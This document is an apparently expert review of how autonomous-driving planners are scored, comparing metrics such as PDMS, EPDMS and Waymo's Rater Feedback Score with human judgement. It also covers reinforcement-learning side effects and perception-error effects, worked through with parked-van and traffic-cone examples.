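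Trained drivers also make mistakes, so a human score below 1 is not a fault in itself. The WA-JEPA planner's score of 91.7 does not show that planners have overtaken people, because the human score of 0.90 does not include the filter, which would have given the drivers full marks for lane keeping. Adding the filter to the published averages would raise the human score to roughly 0.95.

PDMS has no filter, so it allows a fairer comparison between planners and human drivers. *SimWAM* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) lists a PDMS of 94.8 for human drivers and 91.9 for its own planner. Almost all of the 5.2 points that the human drivers lost were for progress, because they covered 87.5% of the reference distance. Some planners already score higher on progress. Wang and colleagues, whose study of displacement error is cited above, list a progress score of 91.3 for DriveSuprim, which has a PDMS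 of 93.5. A planner that matched the human drivers on safety and comfort could beat their score just by driving further in four seconds, even if people did not prefer that driving.

### Choosing between two paths

To test whether people agree with EPDMS about such cases, Song and colleagues collected 5,730 pairs of paths from NAVSIM, 1,166 of them for testing. Each pair contains the path the human drove and an alternative from a fixed library.

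In 663 of the test pairs, one path leaves the lane and the other stays in it but has a progress score at least 0.2 lower. Either the human's path or the alternative may be the one that leaves the lane. In the other 503 pairs, the two paths differ only in progress. The human drove slowly, with a progress score of 0.75 or less, and the alternative scores at least 0.2 higher.

The paper's main author labelled every test pair and discarded those without a clear preference. The author preferred the human path in 608 of the lane pairs (92%) and 304 of the progress pairs (60%), so they often judged caution to be right, but far from always.

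EPDMS gave the higher score to the labelled winner in only 41.4% of the pairs. The researchers then trained their own judge, also called DriveCritic, which is a vision-language model that takes images and text and answers in text. It receives three camera views, an overhead map with the two paths, the car's speed and acceleration, and the sub-scores for lane keeping and progress. It matched the label in 76.0% of pairs, compared with 48.0% before training. The much larger GPT-5 reached 55.2% without training on the task.

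EPDMS did worse than chance, but this does not mean that it ranks most driving wrongly, because the researchers looked for pairs in which the score and the driver were likely to differ. In the progress pairs, all the other sub-scores are perfect, so EPDMS always ranks the faster path higher. It was therefore right in the 199 pairs in which the faster path was labelled as better and wrong in the other 304. Subtracting the progress pairs from the total shows that it was right in about 43% of the lane pairs.

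The test also seems to have used EPDMS without the human filter. The filter would have cancelled the lane-keeping penalty where the human left the lane to keep moving, and the human path would then have scored higher because it made more progress. That would probably have corrected many of the errors in the lane pairs, but none in the progress pairs. The 41.4% is therefore better evidence about the rules without the filter than about the full benchmark score.

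The 76.0% is also hard to interpret because the human path won 912 of the 1,166 pairs, so always picking it would score 78.2%. The judge is not told which path is the human one, and the researchers put the two in random order, but it may have learned to recognise human paths by some other cue. The training labels encouraged this, because the researchers assumed that the human path was better in the 2,626 lane pairs used for training. They included pairs in which the human stayed in the lane so that the judge could not succeed by always choosing the path that left it, but these pairs do not stop it from picking out the human path.

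GPT-5 labelled the progress pairs used for training, following instructions based on the author's own guideline. With these instructions it agreed with the author 82% of the time on the test set. Its 55.2% came from a more general prompt and included the lane pairs, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but the gap suggests that a good part of the task is learning one person's guideline. The researchers did not measure whether other people would have given the same labels, and the crowd studies suggest that people would often have labelled close pairs differently.

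The judge's answers also depend partly on the order in which the two paths are presented. When the researchers swapped the order, it picked the same path in 81.8% of pairs. Its input also covers only a single moment, which can lead to mistakes when a traffic light is about to change.

### Telling reasonable driving from unreasonable

Sun, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *DriveJudge*, tested scores on single drives instead of pairs. They started with more than 300,000 driving clips published by their employer, the chip company NVIDIA, and picked out stretches in which the human driver scored badly on the EPDMS rules. Annotators then judged whether the driving was reasonable in the circumstances. The researchers cut 10,732 labelled stretches into 33,577 two-second windows, 15.3% of which were failures.

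The examples show why it is hard to judge driving by fixed rules. Annotators called it reasonable for a driver to cross a double yellow line to get around a stopped truck, but unreasonable for another driver, who broke the same rule, to stay in the opposite lane for too long.

DriveJudge, the scoring system that Sun and colleagues trained on these labels, is designed to identify which rules matter in a scene. A vision-language model takes the camera images and an overhead map and marks each of seven rules as useful or questionable. Ordinary software then calculates the score from the useful ones. In the example of the parked van, dropping the lane-keeping rule lowers the maximum score from 16 points to 14. The nudge then scores 14/14 = 1, and hanging back scores 12.5/14 = 0.89. This serves the same purpose as the human filter but doesn't require a recorded driver who made the same choice.

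The training labels for the rules come from the annotators' verdicts. If the annotators found a drive reasonable but a rule gave it a low score, the researchers trained the model to treat that rule as not applicable. They also did this for the collision and time-to-collision rules, so the model could in principle learn to ignore a safety rule, although its instructions describe both as always critical.

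Sun and colleagues compared the scores on 1,083 test windows, 23.3% of which were failures. Their main measure was AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen reasonable drive scores higher than a randomly chosen unreasonable one, which is 50% for guessing.

| Method | AUC | Accuracy with a pass mark of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| EPDMS | 57.67% | 43.95% |
| GPT-5.4, scoring directly | 48.59% | 72.48% |
| Gemini 3.1, scoring directly | 56.61% | 65.26% |
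| DriveJudge (larger version) | 78.90% | 84.03% |

A baseline that calls every drive reasonable would be right 76.7% of the time. GPT-5.4 is less accurate, at 72.48%, and its AUC is no better than guessing. DriveJudge does clearly better than the baseline on both measures.

Having a model choose the rules also worked better than having the same kind of model score the drives directly. After similar training, a smaller model that gave direct scores had an AUC of 68.67%, compared with 77.95% for one that chose the rules. The researchers say this is because these models understand the situation fairly well but are poor at judging distances, which the rules can measure exactly.

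As with DriveCritic, how the researchers selected the drives makes EPDMS look worse than it would in general. Every stretch had already scored badly on some rule, so the test measures only how well EPDMS separates good driving from bad among its own low scorers. Telling ordinary good driving from dangerous driving should be easier, but this was not tested. The dataset also can't show how often EPDMS scores bad driving highly, because a driver who kept to every rule but alarmed everyone nearby would never have been included.

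Choosing the right rules cannot remove all disagreement with people either. When the researchers used the annotators' own verdicts to decide which rules to drop, the best settings they found matched those verdicts only 93.8% of the time.

The researchers also scored eight versions of existing planners with both DriveJudge and EPDMS. DriveJudge's scores were higher for every planner, by 5.7 to 6.9 points out of 100, but the two methods ranked only one of the 28 pairs of planners differently, and the difference there was tiny. EPDMS may therefore be unreliable for judging a particular nudge but still decent for ranking planners whose mistakes are similar. All eight come from three closely related families, so the agreement might not extend to a planner that drives very differently.

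### The same pairs after filtering

Sun and colleagues also tested DriveJudge on the pairs from DriveCritic. They first removed 304 of the 1,166 test pairs as ambiguous, leaving 862. A pair was ambiguous if, for example, one car crept forward while the other stayed still and either choice was fine.

| Method | Original 1,166 pairs | Remaining 862 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Always choosing the human path | 78.2% | 70.5% |
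| EPDMS | 41.4% | 56.5% |
| DriveCritic | 76.0% | 76.3% |
| DriveJudge (larger version) | not tested | 82.8% |

One option in each of the remaining pairs is the recorded human path, which has zero displacement error, so ranking by displacement error always selects it. The 70.53% that the paper reports for displacement error, well above the figure for EPDMS, is therefore the share of pairs that the human path won. The same would happen in any test that includes the recording among the choices.

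The counts indicate that the filtering removed the progress pairs in which the label favoured the slower human. There were 304 such pairs, and the number of pairs won by the human path fell by the same amount, from 912 to 608, which accounts for all the removed pairs. EPDMS necessarily gets such progress pairs wrong. Its number of correct answers barely changed, from about 483 to 487, so almost all the removed pairs were ones it had got wrong.

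The filtering therefore seems to have removed every progress pair in which the more cautious driving was preferred and kept every pair in which the less cautious driving was preferred. If so, DriveJudge's 82.8% is weak evidence that it can recognise when driving slowly is the right choice, which was the harder half of the original question. It also cannot show that EPDMS is better than the original test suggested.

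After training only on annotators' verdicts on single drives, the smaller version of DriveJudge chose the labelled path in 58.8% of pairs, barely more than EPDMS. Learning which drives are reasonable seems to have helped it little in choosing between two paths. Further training on DriveCritic's training pairs raised its score to 80.6%. In those pairs, the labelled path was nearly always the human one if the two paths differed in lane keeping.

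Sun and colleagues attribute the test labels to GPT-4, with human checks, but Song and colleagues report that their main author labelled the same test set. The two papers share two authors, so a test by an unconnected group, with several people labelling each pair, would be valuable.

### Comparing plans with graded trajectories

PDMS and EPDMS need a list of every object in the scene, which is hard to provide in the strangest situations. Xu and colleagues give the example of a flock of birds on the road, for which time to collision is difficult to define. The two scores' rules can also be too strict in an emergency. A car that puts a wheel off the road to avoid a crash scores zero because it has left the drivable area.

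Waymo therefore uses the Rater Feedback Score (RFS), which relies on human grades, for its own benchmark of rare scenes. The dataset has 4,021 driving segments, about 12 hours of driving. Raters watch a segment and find the moment when the car needs to make a decision. A prediction model generates up to 64 possible trajectories from that moment, and software reduces them to a varied selection, usually of fewer than 12. The raters pick three, at least one of which must be a good choice, and grade each out of 10 using the deductions described earlier. The best of the three always gets at least 6.

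Raters can move forward in the recording while grading to see what other road users did next. This helps them spot collisions, but hindsight can also influence their grades.

A new plan gets its score from the graded trajectories it resembles. RFS compares positions after three and five seconds and draws a rectangle, called a trust region, around each graded trajectory. At 11 m/s or more, the region extends 1 m to each side and 4 m ahead and behind after three seconds, and 1.8 m and 7.2 m after five. At lower speeds the regions shrink, down to half this size below 1.4 m/s. Inside the region, the plan receives the full grade. Outside it, the score drops quickly:

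score = grade × 0.1^(r − 1)

Here r is the plan's distance from the graded trajectory divided by the size of the region, using whichever direction gives the larger value. RFS takes the best score from the three trajectories at each moment, averages the two moments, and raises any result below 4 to 4. For a trajectory with a grade of 10, a plan 40% beyond the region's edge at both moments scores about 4.

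In the parked van example, suppose raters give the wide pass 10, waiting 9 and squeezing past 8, and the car passes at 5 m/s. The trust region then extends 0.69 m to each side after three seconds and 1.24 m after five. For simplicity, the sideways distances between the plans are the same at both times.

| New plan | RFS |
|---|---|
| Pass wide at 5 m/s | 10 |
| Squeeze past at 5 m/s, half a metre from the van | 10 |
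| Pass 0.6 m closer than that, scraping the van | 9 |
| Pass wide, but slow down to 3 m/s first | 4 |

Squeezing past scores 10 under RFS, although the raters gave it 8, because it is only half a metre from the wide pass and so falls inside that trajectory's region. The plan that scrapes the van scores 8 for its position after three seconds and 10 for its position after five, since RFS has no separate check for collisions. The slow, careful pass is 6 m behind the fast one after three seconds and matches none of the trajectories the raters graded, so it gets the minimum score.

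RFS will often work better than this in real scenes, because the raters choose three clearly different trajectories. But the example shows two general limits. RFS cannot reliably distinguish plans that differ by less than the size of a trust region, which at city speeds includes much of the difference between a comfortable gap and an alarming one. It also gives the same score to a turn in the wrong direction and to a sensible plan unlike any the raters graded. In one of the paper's examples, a planner turns right where every graded trajectory turns left, and it gets 4. A plan that closely follows a trajectory graded 1 also gets 4.

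Xu and colleagues tested RFS by improving a simple planner in three steps that they expected to help, such as giving it more cameras. The score rose with each step, from 7.14 to 7.39. They also examined examples by eye. Neither check compared RFS with people's grades of new plans, which would be the direct test. The paper also gives no figure for how often raters agree with each other.

Across 19 entries to Waymo's public competition, lower displacement error was only weakly associated with higher RFS. WayNet had one of the lowest displacement errors, 2.8 m, but a lower RFS than most entries. HMVLM had one of the highest RFS results despite a larger displacement error than many entries. Xu and colleagues conclude that displacement error is not enough to judge driving in rare scenes. That seems right, but the weak association shows only that the two measures differ, not which is closer to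 human judgement.

### Does a high PDMS predict good closed-loop driving?

A planner's score over four seconds could also be checked against how it drives when its actions affect what happens next. Wang and colleagues gathered published results for eight planners with both a PDMS from NAVSIM and a driving score from Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test with 220 short routes in the CARLA simulator.

The rank correlation was 0.90, where 1 would mean that the two benchmarks put the planners in exactly the same order. A correlation this strong is very unlikely to be chance, even with only eight planners. The same paper reports a correlation of only −0.36 for displacement error, though its published figures give −0.14. PDMS is far more informative on either figure.

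Among the sub-scores, progress had the highest correlation with closed-loop driving, at 0.83, and avoiding collisions had the lowest, at 0.45. Collisions probably matter more than this suggests, because all eight planners scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on avoiding them, which left very little variation to correlate with closed-loop driving.

The clearest disagreement is over SafeDrive, which came third on PDMS but fifth in closed-loop driving. It had the best results for collisions, road boundaries and time to collision. Wang and colleagues attribute its lower closed-loop ranking to excessive caution, which Bench2Drive penalises, but their own figures make this doubtful. SafeDrive made more progress in NAVSIM than VADv2 and Hydra-NeXt, yet both beat it in closed-loop driving. According to the paper, the version of the driving score used for this comparison also leaves out the penalty for driving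 too slowly and reports speed separately. SafeDrive's lower score may have another cause or be partly chance, since the same planner's driving score can vary by about 5 points between runs.

Eight planners are too few to show which version of the formula is best. Multiplying only the sub-scores for collisions, road boundaries and progress gives the same correlation of 0.90, and so does adding those for road boundaries and progress. The planners also differ in their sensors and training data, so the correlation does not show that raising one planner's PDMS would improve its driving.

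A good ranking can also hide a large difference in absolute performance. The WA-JEPA planner scored 99.4 out of 100 for avoiding collisions in NAVSIM, but 69 in 436 closed-loop scenarios in HUGSIM, a photorealistic simulator. Many of those scenarios were designed to be difficult, and small errors also have time to build up. Wang and colleagues describe how a car driving slightly too slowly may lose only a couple of points over four seconds, but on a longer route it may miss a green light and fall further behind.

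Closed-loop driving is a harder test than NAVSIM, but its score doesn't measure human judgement either. Bench2Drive's driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by 0.6 for each collision with a vehicle and 0.5 for each collision with a pedestrian. A planner that hits another car and then finishes the route scores 60, while one that drives faultlessly for 55% of the route and then stays behind a parked van scores 55. Like PDMS, the driving score rewards progress and multiplies by penalties for safety violations, so the two would tend to agree even if people rejected both.

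## Experiments that train planners to raise the score

A score that ranks existing planners reasonably well may stop doing so once researchers train planners to raise it. Training reinforces any behaviour that earns a higher score, including behaviour the score's designers never considered. For example, if waiting behind a parked van scores slightly higher than driving around it, a planner trained on that score will tend to wait.

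Researchers use two main methods to raise the score. In one, a network learns to predict the score each candidate trajectory would get under the rules, and the car takes the candidate with the highest predicted score. In the other, a planner makes several attempts at a scene, software scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely.

### Scorers that learn the rules

A car on the road cannot calculate its own NAVSIM score, because the calculation requires the true positions of objects and lanes. *Designing Versatile Samples for Learned Trajectory Scoring* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Hydra-MDP, a planner from 2024, instead uses a network to predict the sub-scores from sensor data. During training, rule-based software grades the trajectories in a fixed library, and the network learns to predict those grades. Unlike recordings of human driving, the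 grades also cover trajectories that no sensible driver would choose.

The library is the same for every scene, so it may contain no paths near the boundary between pass and fail in a particular scene. Scorers that learn from a planner's own proposals also have few examples near that boundary, because a competent planner makes few proposals that only just fail. Yet of two paths a few centimetres apart, one can pass the check for staying on the road and the other can fail it.

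Li and colleagues therefore built training examples around that point. They shifted the recorded human path sideways towards the edge of the road, or moved the car further along the path towards the vehicle ahead. They aimed for one near-miss and three violations in each series. With a vehicle ahead, the near-miss leaves a gap of 0.5 m, and in the violations the car overlaps the vehicle by 0.2, 0.6 and 1 m. The researchers trained scorers for two existing planners and left the planners unchanged.

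| How the trajectory is chosen | DiffusionDrive, EPDMS | MeanFuser, EPDMS |
|---|---|---|
| Original planner | 88.3 | 89.5 |
| Scorer trained on the planner's proposals | 89.7 | 90.1 |
| With random extra examples | 89.7 | 90.2 |
| With designed extra examples | 90.1 | 90.4 |
| Best proposal in each scene, chosen with the true scores | 95.9 | 94.3 |

Random examples hardly helped, so the gain came from where the examples were rather than how many there were. The gain was small, and progress and lane keeping got slightly worse on both planners. The last row shows a much larger possible gain, because the planners had already proposed trajectories that would have scored about 4 to 6 points higher, but the scorers didn't pick them.

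Improving a scorer of this kind makes it better at predicting the results of the rules, but may not make it better at predicting what people think. A car that comes within half a metre of the one in front without hitting it passes the collision rule, although many passengers would not consider that a success.

### Reinforcing a planner's better attempts

The second method usually relies on group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that researchers first developed for language models. The planner produces a group of plans for the same scene, and each plan gets a reward, such as its EPDMS. GRPO then compares each reward with the rest of the group:

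advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes plans with a positive advantage more likely and plans with a negative one less likely. Most versions of this training limit how much one update can change a plan's probability and penalise the planner for differing too much from the planner first trained on human driving.

Suppose a planner makes four attempts at passing the parked van in a scene where the recorded driver waited. Nudging out of the lane scores 0.875, hanging back scores 0.906, and clipping the van scores 0.

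| Four attempts | Advantage of each nudge | Advantage of the other plan |
|---|---|---|
| Three nudges, one clips the van | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| Three nudges, one hangs back | −0.58 | +1.73 |
| Four nudges | 0 | – |

GRPO reinforces the nudge early in training, when some attempts still hit the van, but discourages it just as strongly once the collisions have stopped. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, a difference of 0.03 in the score has as much influence as the difference between passing safely and crashing. This matters because EPDMS is least reliable as a guide to what people prefer when the differences in score are small.

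A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division. *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules* (Dagda, Asodia and colleagues, 2026) compares it with two other versions. With Dr. GRPO, hanging back would have an advantage of only 0.02, while clipping the van would have one of −0.66.

Zhao and colleagues used GRPO to raise their planner's PDMS from 90.3 to 91.9. The share of plans that left the drivable area, which people care about, fell from 2.0% to 0.9%. Progress rose from 84.0 to 86.5, while the score for avoiding collisions fell from 98.6 to 98.5. Training penalised forward departures from the original plan only a fifth as heavily as sideways ones, which made it easier to change speed than path.

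### Poutine, AutoVLA and rewards from human grades

Waymo's RFS is based on people's grades, so it might seem a safer training target than a set of rules. Comparing two planners appears to offer a test of this. Poutine used RFS as its reward, while AutoVLA used displacement error on Waymo's data. In the survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) list an RFS of 7.99 for Poutine and 7.56 for AutoVLA.

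Both planners build on the same 3-billion-parameter vision-language model, but they learned to drive from different data. Poutine also had the lower displacement error over five seconds (2.74 m, compared with 2.96 m for AutoVLA), even though AutoVLA's reward was based on that measure. This suggests that the training data, or something else about the planners, explains at least part of the difference.

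Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe a more controlled experiment in *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning*. They retrained AutoVLA and three other planners on Waymo's recordings, then applied reinforcement learning with an RFS reward on 338 of the graded driving sequences, holding out 100 for testing. AutoVLA's RFS on the held-out sequences rose only from 6.74 to 6.79, so switching to a reward based on human grades did not help it much.

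Lu and colleagues attribute such small gains to a lack of variety in the planners' attempts. A planner trained on one recorded path per scene tends to make attempts that resemble that path. The attempts then earn nearly equal rewards, and GRPO learns little because it relies on the differences between them. Even when the researchers picked the best of 128 attempts in each scene, all four planners scored below the recorded human drivers' average of 8.13.

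The DIAL planner makes two attempts for each of eight intentions, such as turning left, changing lane or slowing down, so it compares 16 plans that can differ in more than small details. Its held-out RFS rose from 7.70 to 8.21, but reached at most 7.99 when all 16 attempts shared one intention.

DIAL's score of 8.21 is slightly above the human score, but it covers only the 100 held-out sequences, while the human score covers all the graded scenes. The researchers also chose the version that scored highest on those 100 sequences, so its score is somewhat higher than it would be on new scenes.

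Much of the gain did not carry over to unfamiliar scenes. A planner trained on only a few hundred graded scenes can partly memorize which trajectories score well in them. DIAL's RFS rose by 1.26 over the whole graded set, which is mostly training data, but by only 0.52 on the held-out part. Zhao and colleagues found a proportionally larger gap. Their planner improved from 7.99 to 8.29 on the scenes used for reinforcement learning, which put it above the human drivers, but only from 7.77 to 7.84 on Waymo's separate test set.

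### Two ways to game RFS

Lu and colleagues also identify two weaknesses in RFS that training could exploit. RFS checks a plan's position only at three and five seconds, so a plan could be in the right place at both times and still touch the parked van in between. RFS also counts only the best match, so a planner could learn to copy the highly graded path that is easiest to reproduce in the training scenes, without learning when that path is appropriate.

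They changed the training reward to address both problems, while still testing with the standard RFS. The new reward compares positions every second. It also combines all the graded trajectories instead of taking the best match:

reward at each moment = Σ (weight × grade × closeness)

weight = exp(τ × grade) / Σ exp(τ × grade)

Closeness is 1 inside the trust region around a graded trajectory and falls towards 0 outside it. A larger τ gives more weight to the highest grades. The weights depend only on the grades, so the planner cannot change them by moving towards a particular path.

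This reward can also favour a plan simply because the raters graded a similar one. In the van example, the raters gave the wide pass 10, waiting 9 and the close pass 8. With a τ of 0.3, the weights are 0.44, 0.32 and 0.24. At the three-second mark, the wide pass also falls inside the region around the close pass, so it earns 4.4 + 1.9 = 6.3. Waiting is far from both and earns only 2.9, although the raters graded it just one point below the wide pass.

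The researchers tested the two changes separately and together:

| Training reward | Best RFS on held-out sequences | RFS on all graded sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Best match, at 3 and 5 seconds | 7.99 | 8.33 |
| Best match, every second | 7.97 | 8.43 |
| Weighted, at 3 and 5 seconds (τ = 1) | 8.15 | 8.49 |
| Weighted, every second (τ = 1) | 8.13 | 8.73 |
| Weighted, every second (τ = 0.3) | 8.21 | 8.63 |
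| Plain average, every second | 7.83 | 8.10 |

Combining the grades seems to help, though differences of this size on 100 sequences are uncertain. Checking every second did not raise the held-out score, but it may still have produced the intended improvement, because the standard RFS does not measure what happens between three and five seconds. Testing this would require examining the planned paths in that interval.

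There is therefore only a suspicion that the planner exploited the gap between the two moments, but there is better evidence that it overfitted. In one of the runs with a single intention, RFS kept rising on the training sequences, to 8.16, while it fell on the held-out ones. Lu and colleagues call this a sign of reward hacking, where a system raises its reward without doing the task better. The result shows that the planner learned something specific to the training scenes, but not that it used either of the two weaknesses.

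### A learned reward compared with explicit rules

Rule-based rewards need labelled positions for every object, which most recorded driving lacks. *DriveReward* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead trained a small vision-language model to judge a trajectory from the front camera image. The model predicts the PDMS sub-scores and two additional ones, which cover whether the car follows its route instructions and whether it runs a red light or crosses a solid line. The training labels came from NAVSIM's rules, a larger AI model and a comparison with the recorded route, so matching them does not show that the model agrees with people.

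On the researchers' own test, the model was right about collisions 80.6% of the time and about road boundaries 81.2%. The researchers then used its predicted PDMS as a reward for reinforcement learning and compared it with PDMS calculated from the rules.

| Reward | Smaller planner, PDMS | Larger planner, PDMS | Larger planner, closed-loop driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 80.8 | 85.6 | 40.2 |
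| Learned PDMS | 82.2 | 86.8 | 51.4 |
| Rule-based PDMS | 83.3 | 87.9 | 55.0 |
| Rule-based PDMS and the two new scores | 83.3 | 88.4 | 57.1 |

The learned reward achieved a little over half of the rules' gain on NAVSIM and about three-quarters in the closed-loop simulator. It is therefore useful where nobody has labelled the objects. Where labels exist, the rules worked better, and the learned scores were more useful as an addition to them than as a replacement.

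The model was less successful at choosing among four plans from an existing planner. Its choices raised the average PDMS from 90.3 to 90.5, while always choosing the best plan would have given 93.0. The gain came entirely from the progress score, which rose from 84.4 to 87.1. The scores for collisions, road boundaries and time to collision all fell, so it is doubtful that people would have preferred the new choices.

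### The case for rule-based rewards

According to Yang and colleagues, rules are widely used because they take little compute, give the same result every time, and let an engineer look up why a plan lost points. They add that fixed rules often fail to capture whether a lane change looks natural or whether a car gives way at the right moment.

Rules also catch dangers that displacement error barely reflects. Rao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration*, created thousands of smooth variations on the human path in each NAVSIM scene and scored them in simulation. Of the paths they kept as training examples, 49% got the maximum score and 34% scored zero. A planner trained only to stay near the recorded path cannot directly tell which small departures are harmless and which end in a collision.

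Another advantage is that rules can come from a public document. Dagda and colleagues turned parts of the UK Highway Code into three checks, on driving at a speed that suits the conditions, keeping a safe following distance, and giving way to pedestrians and cyclists. Each check scores 1 if the car's next action complies and −1 if it doesn't. The reward averages the scores of the checks that apply, and also includes a penalty for departing from an expert's action.

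On held-out recordings from the CARLA simulator, the best version raised the share of checks passed from 92.9% to 97.6%. The same checks supplied both the reward and the test, so this mainly shows that the training worked. The reward leaves out comfort and completing the trip. The facts behind the checks, such as whether a pedestrian is waiting to cross, come from a vision-language model that can be wrong. But anyone who disagrees with a score can see which rule to dispute, which is much harder when the score comes from a neural network.

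### Training on paths that outscore the human driver

Rao and colleagues used the variations on the human path to train a planner called DriveSTA. For each scene, they searched for paths that scored at least 95 and got full marks on collisions, road boundaries, time to collision, comfort and driving direction. They found about 27 alternatives per scene in 95,998 scenes.

The planner proposes 64 trajectories, and training matches different alternative paths to different proposals. Without this step, only the proposal nearest to the human path would have a target path. A separate scorer learns from both good and bad paths, then chooses among the proposals. Matching proposals this way, with nothing else changed, raised the PDMS of the chosen trajectory from 93.8 to 94.4.

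In 55% of the scenes with alternatives, at least one alternative scored higher than the human driver. But human drivers who scored below 95 had nearly always lost points only for progress, so the "better" alternatives in those scenes are mostly paths that cover more ground in four seconds. Some drivers may have been needlessly slow, but others may have slowed down for something the rules don't measure. Song and colleagues' main author preferred the slower human path in 60% of such comparisons, and training on the faster paths would teach a planner the opposite preference in those cases.

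### Have planners overtaken the human driver?

The best planners now score higher on PDMS than the recorded drivers. A version of DriveSTA that also trained on simulated scenes reached 95.6 in November 2026, the highest score among the planners that Rao and colleagues compared. FPD-Drive-Pro scored 95.5 and DriveZero-Scale 95.3. The table compares DriveSTA's scores with the human drivers' scores from Zhao and colleagues.

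| | Human drivers | DriveSTA, larger training set |
|---|---|---|
| No at-fault collision | 100.0 | 99.3 |
| Drivable area | 100.0 | 99.1 |
| Time to collision | 100.0 | 97.4 |
| Comfort | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| Progress | 87.5 | 93.4 |
| PDMS | 94.8 | 95.6 |

The planner outscores the human drivers almost entirely because it makes more progress. If it had made only as much progress as they did, its PDMS would have been about 93. Few people would say it drove better, since it left the drivable area in roughly 110 of the 12,146 test scenes and caused a collision in at least about 80, while the human drivers almost never did either.

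The replayed traffic gives the human drivers an advantage in this comparison, because the other road users were reacting to them and not to the planner. Some of the planner's collisions might therefore not have happened on a real road, but the replay probably does not explain the scenes in which the planner left the drivable area.

The lead over other planners is even less meaningful, because Rao and colleagues trained each version once and reported its best result from repeated evaluations on the test scenes. A difference of 0.1 points could easily be chance. Yang and colleagues also warn that NAVSIM scores are now so close that small differences are hard to interpret.

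On EPDMS, no planner in the same comparison beats WA-JEPA, but it still seems to fall short of the human drivers when the human filter is applied to them too. On HUGSIM's 345 closed-loop episodes, the planner with a PDMS of 95.6 completed only 56% of the route on average. That was still the best average among the planners compared, so training on the rules does seem to help when a planner's actions affect the situations it faces next.

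### Demonstrated and suspected side effects

The drop in comfort is the clearest evidence that raising the score can make driving worse. In the closed-loop experiment by Chen and colleagues, the planner's comfort score fell from 42.9 to 14.8 when they trained it with rule-based PDMS, and to 11.4 with the two extra scores, even though its driving score rose. PDMS includes a comfort rule, but its limits are so loose that nearly every trajectory in NAVSIM passes. If all the plans in a group pass, the rule doesn't lead GRPO to favour the smoother ones.

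Rao and colleagues found something similar on the navhard test set. Adding simulated scenes to the training data raised their planner's EPDMS from 50.8 to 56.1. But in the second stage of the test, the score for consistency between successive plans fell from 70.6 to 32.3. They had trained the planner to raise PDMS, which is calculated from one plan at a time and so cannot penalise inconsistency between plans.

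In both cases, the total score improved while something passengers would notice got much worse. None of these experiments, however, has shown a planner exploiting a loophole, such as driving through the van between the moments that RFS checks. Yang and colleagues suspect that planners sometimes raise a combined score by exploiting an easy component, and recommend looking at each component separately. The gains in progress fit that suspicion, but they would also fit a planner that had learned to stop hesitating. To tell which happened, people would need to compare the planner's driving before and after training, but these experiments relied on automatic scores.

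## Measuring how perception errors change the manoeuvre

A planner with a sensible cost function can still brake unnecessarily or hit an object if its scene estimate is wrong. NAVSIM's scores penalise the collision, but they don't show whether the planner missed the object or detected it and chose a bad manoeuvre. To tell these apart, researchers compare the planner's behaviour when it uses its own scene estimate with its behaviour when it is given the true scene.

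### How researchers usually score perception

Most perception research involves no planner. A detector outputs boxes, each with a confidence, and researchers compare them with boxes that annotators drew around the real objects. Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that match a real object, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. A higher confidence threshold usually raises precision and lowers recall. Average precision (AP) is the area under the curve of precision against recall.

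*nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019), which introduced a dataset of 1,000 driving scenes from Boston and Singapore, counts a box as a match if its centre is close enough to that of a real object of the same class. Its main scores are mean average precision (mAP) and the nuScenes Detection Score (NDS):

mAP = average AP over 10 classes and matching distances of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 m

NDS = (5 × mAP + Σ (1 − min(1, error))) / 10

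The sum covers five average errors for the matched boxes: position, size, orientation, velocity and attributes, such as whether a pedestrian is sitting or standing. NDS can therefore separate detectors with almost the same mAP. The camera-based MonoDIS and the lidar-based PointPillars had mAPs of 30.4% and 30.5%, but their velocity errors were 1.55 and 0.32 m/s, and their NDS was 38.4% and 45.3%. But because the formula caps each error at 1, a velocity error of 10 m/s would have lowered the score no more than one of 1.55 m/s.

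Neither formula includes the ego vehicle's path. As Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020) point out in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, a phantom car directly ahead affects mAP about as much as one 30 m behind, although only the phantom ahead would make the car brake. Small position errors also have little effect on the scores. When the scene estimate placed the parked van half a metre too near the kerb, the car squeezed past it, but the van would still count as correctly detected at three of the four matching distances.

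Both scores remain in use. *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) follows the nuScenes protocol. *DriveMamba* (2026), which describes an end-to-end driving system, reports detection scores separately from planning scores.

### A cone in the wrong place

*Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (Li and Yang, 2023), from the self-driving company QCraft, includes an example that is simple enough to work through by hand. A car 2 m wide is driving along a road 6 m wide, with a traffic cone somewhere ahead. Driving on costs 10 if the cone is within 1 m of the car's centre line and nothing otherwise. Braking hard costs 5 wherever the cone is. So:

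preference for driving on = 5 − 10 × (probability that the cone is in the car's path)

The cone is actually 2 to 3 m to the left, with every position in that range equally likely, so the preference is +5. But the perception system places it 0 to 1 m to the left. The preference becomes −5, and the car brakes hard for a cone it would have passed with at least a metre to spare. Braking would have been the right choice if the cone had been where the car perceived it, so there is nothing wrong with the cost function.

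Other perceived positions show how weakly the size of an error is related to its effect:

| Perceived position of the cone | Size of error | Probability of being in the path | Preference for driving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 3 m left (correct) | 0 m | 0% | +5 |
| 1 to 2 m left | 1 m | 0% | +5 |
| 0.5 to 1.5 m left | 1.5 m | 50% | 0 |
| 0 to 1 m left | 2 m | 100% | −5 |
| 2 to 3 m right | 5 m | 0% | +5 |

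With the largest error, the car correctly keeps driving, but under the nuScenes protocol the error would count as both a missed cone and a false detection at every matching distance. The 2 m error makes the car brake unnecessarily, yet it counts as a correct detection at the 4 m matching distance.

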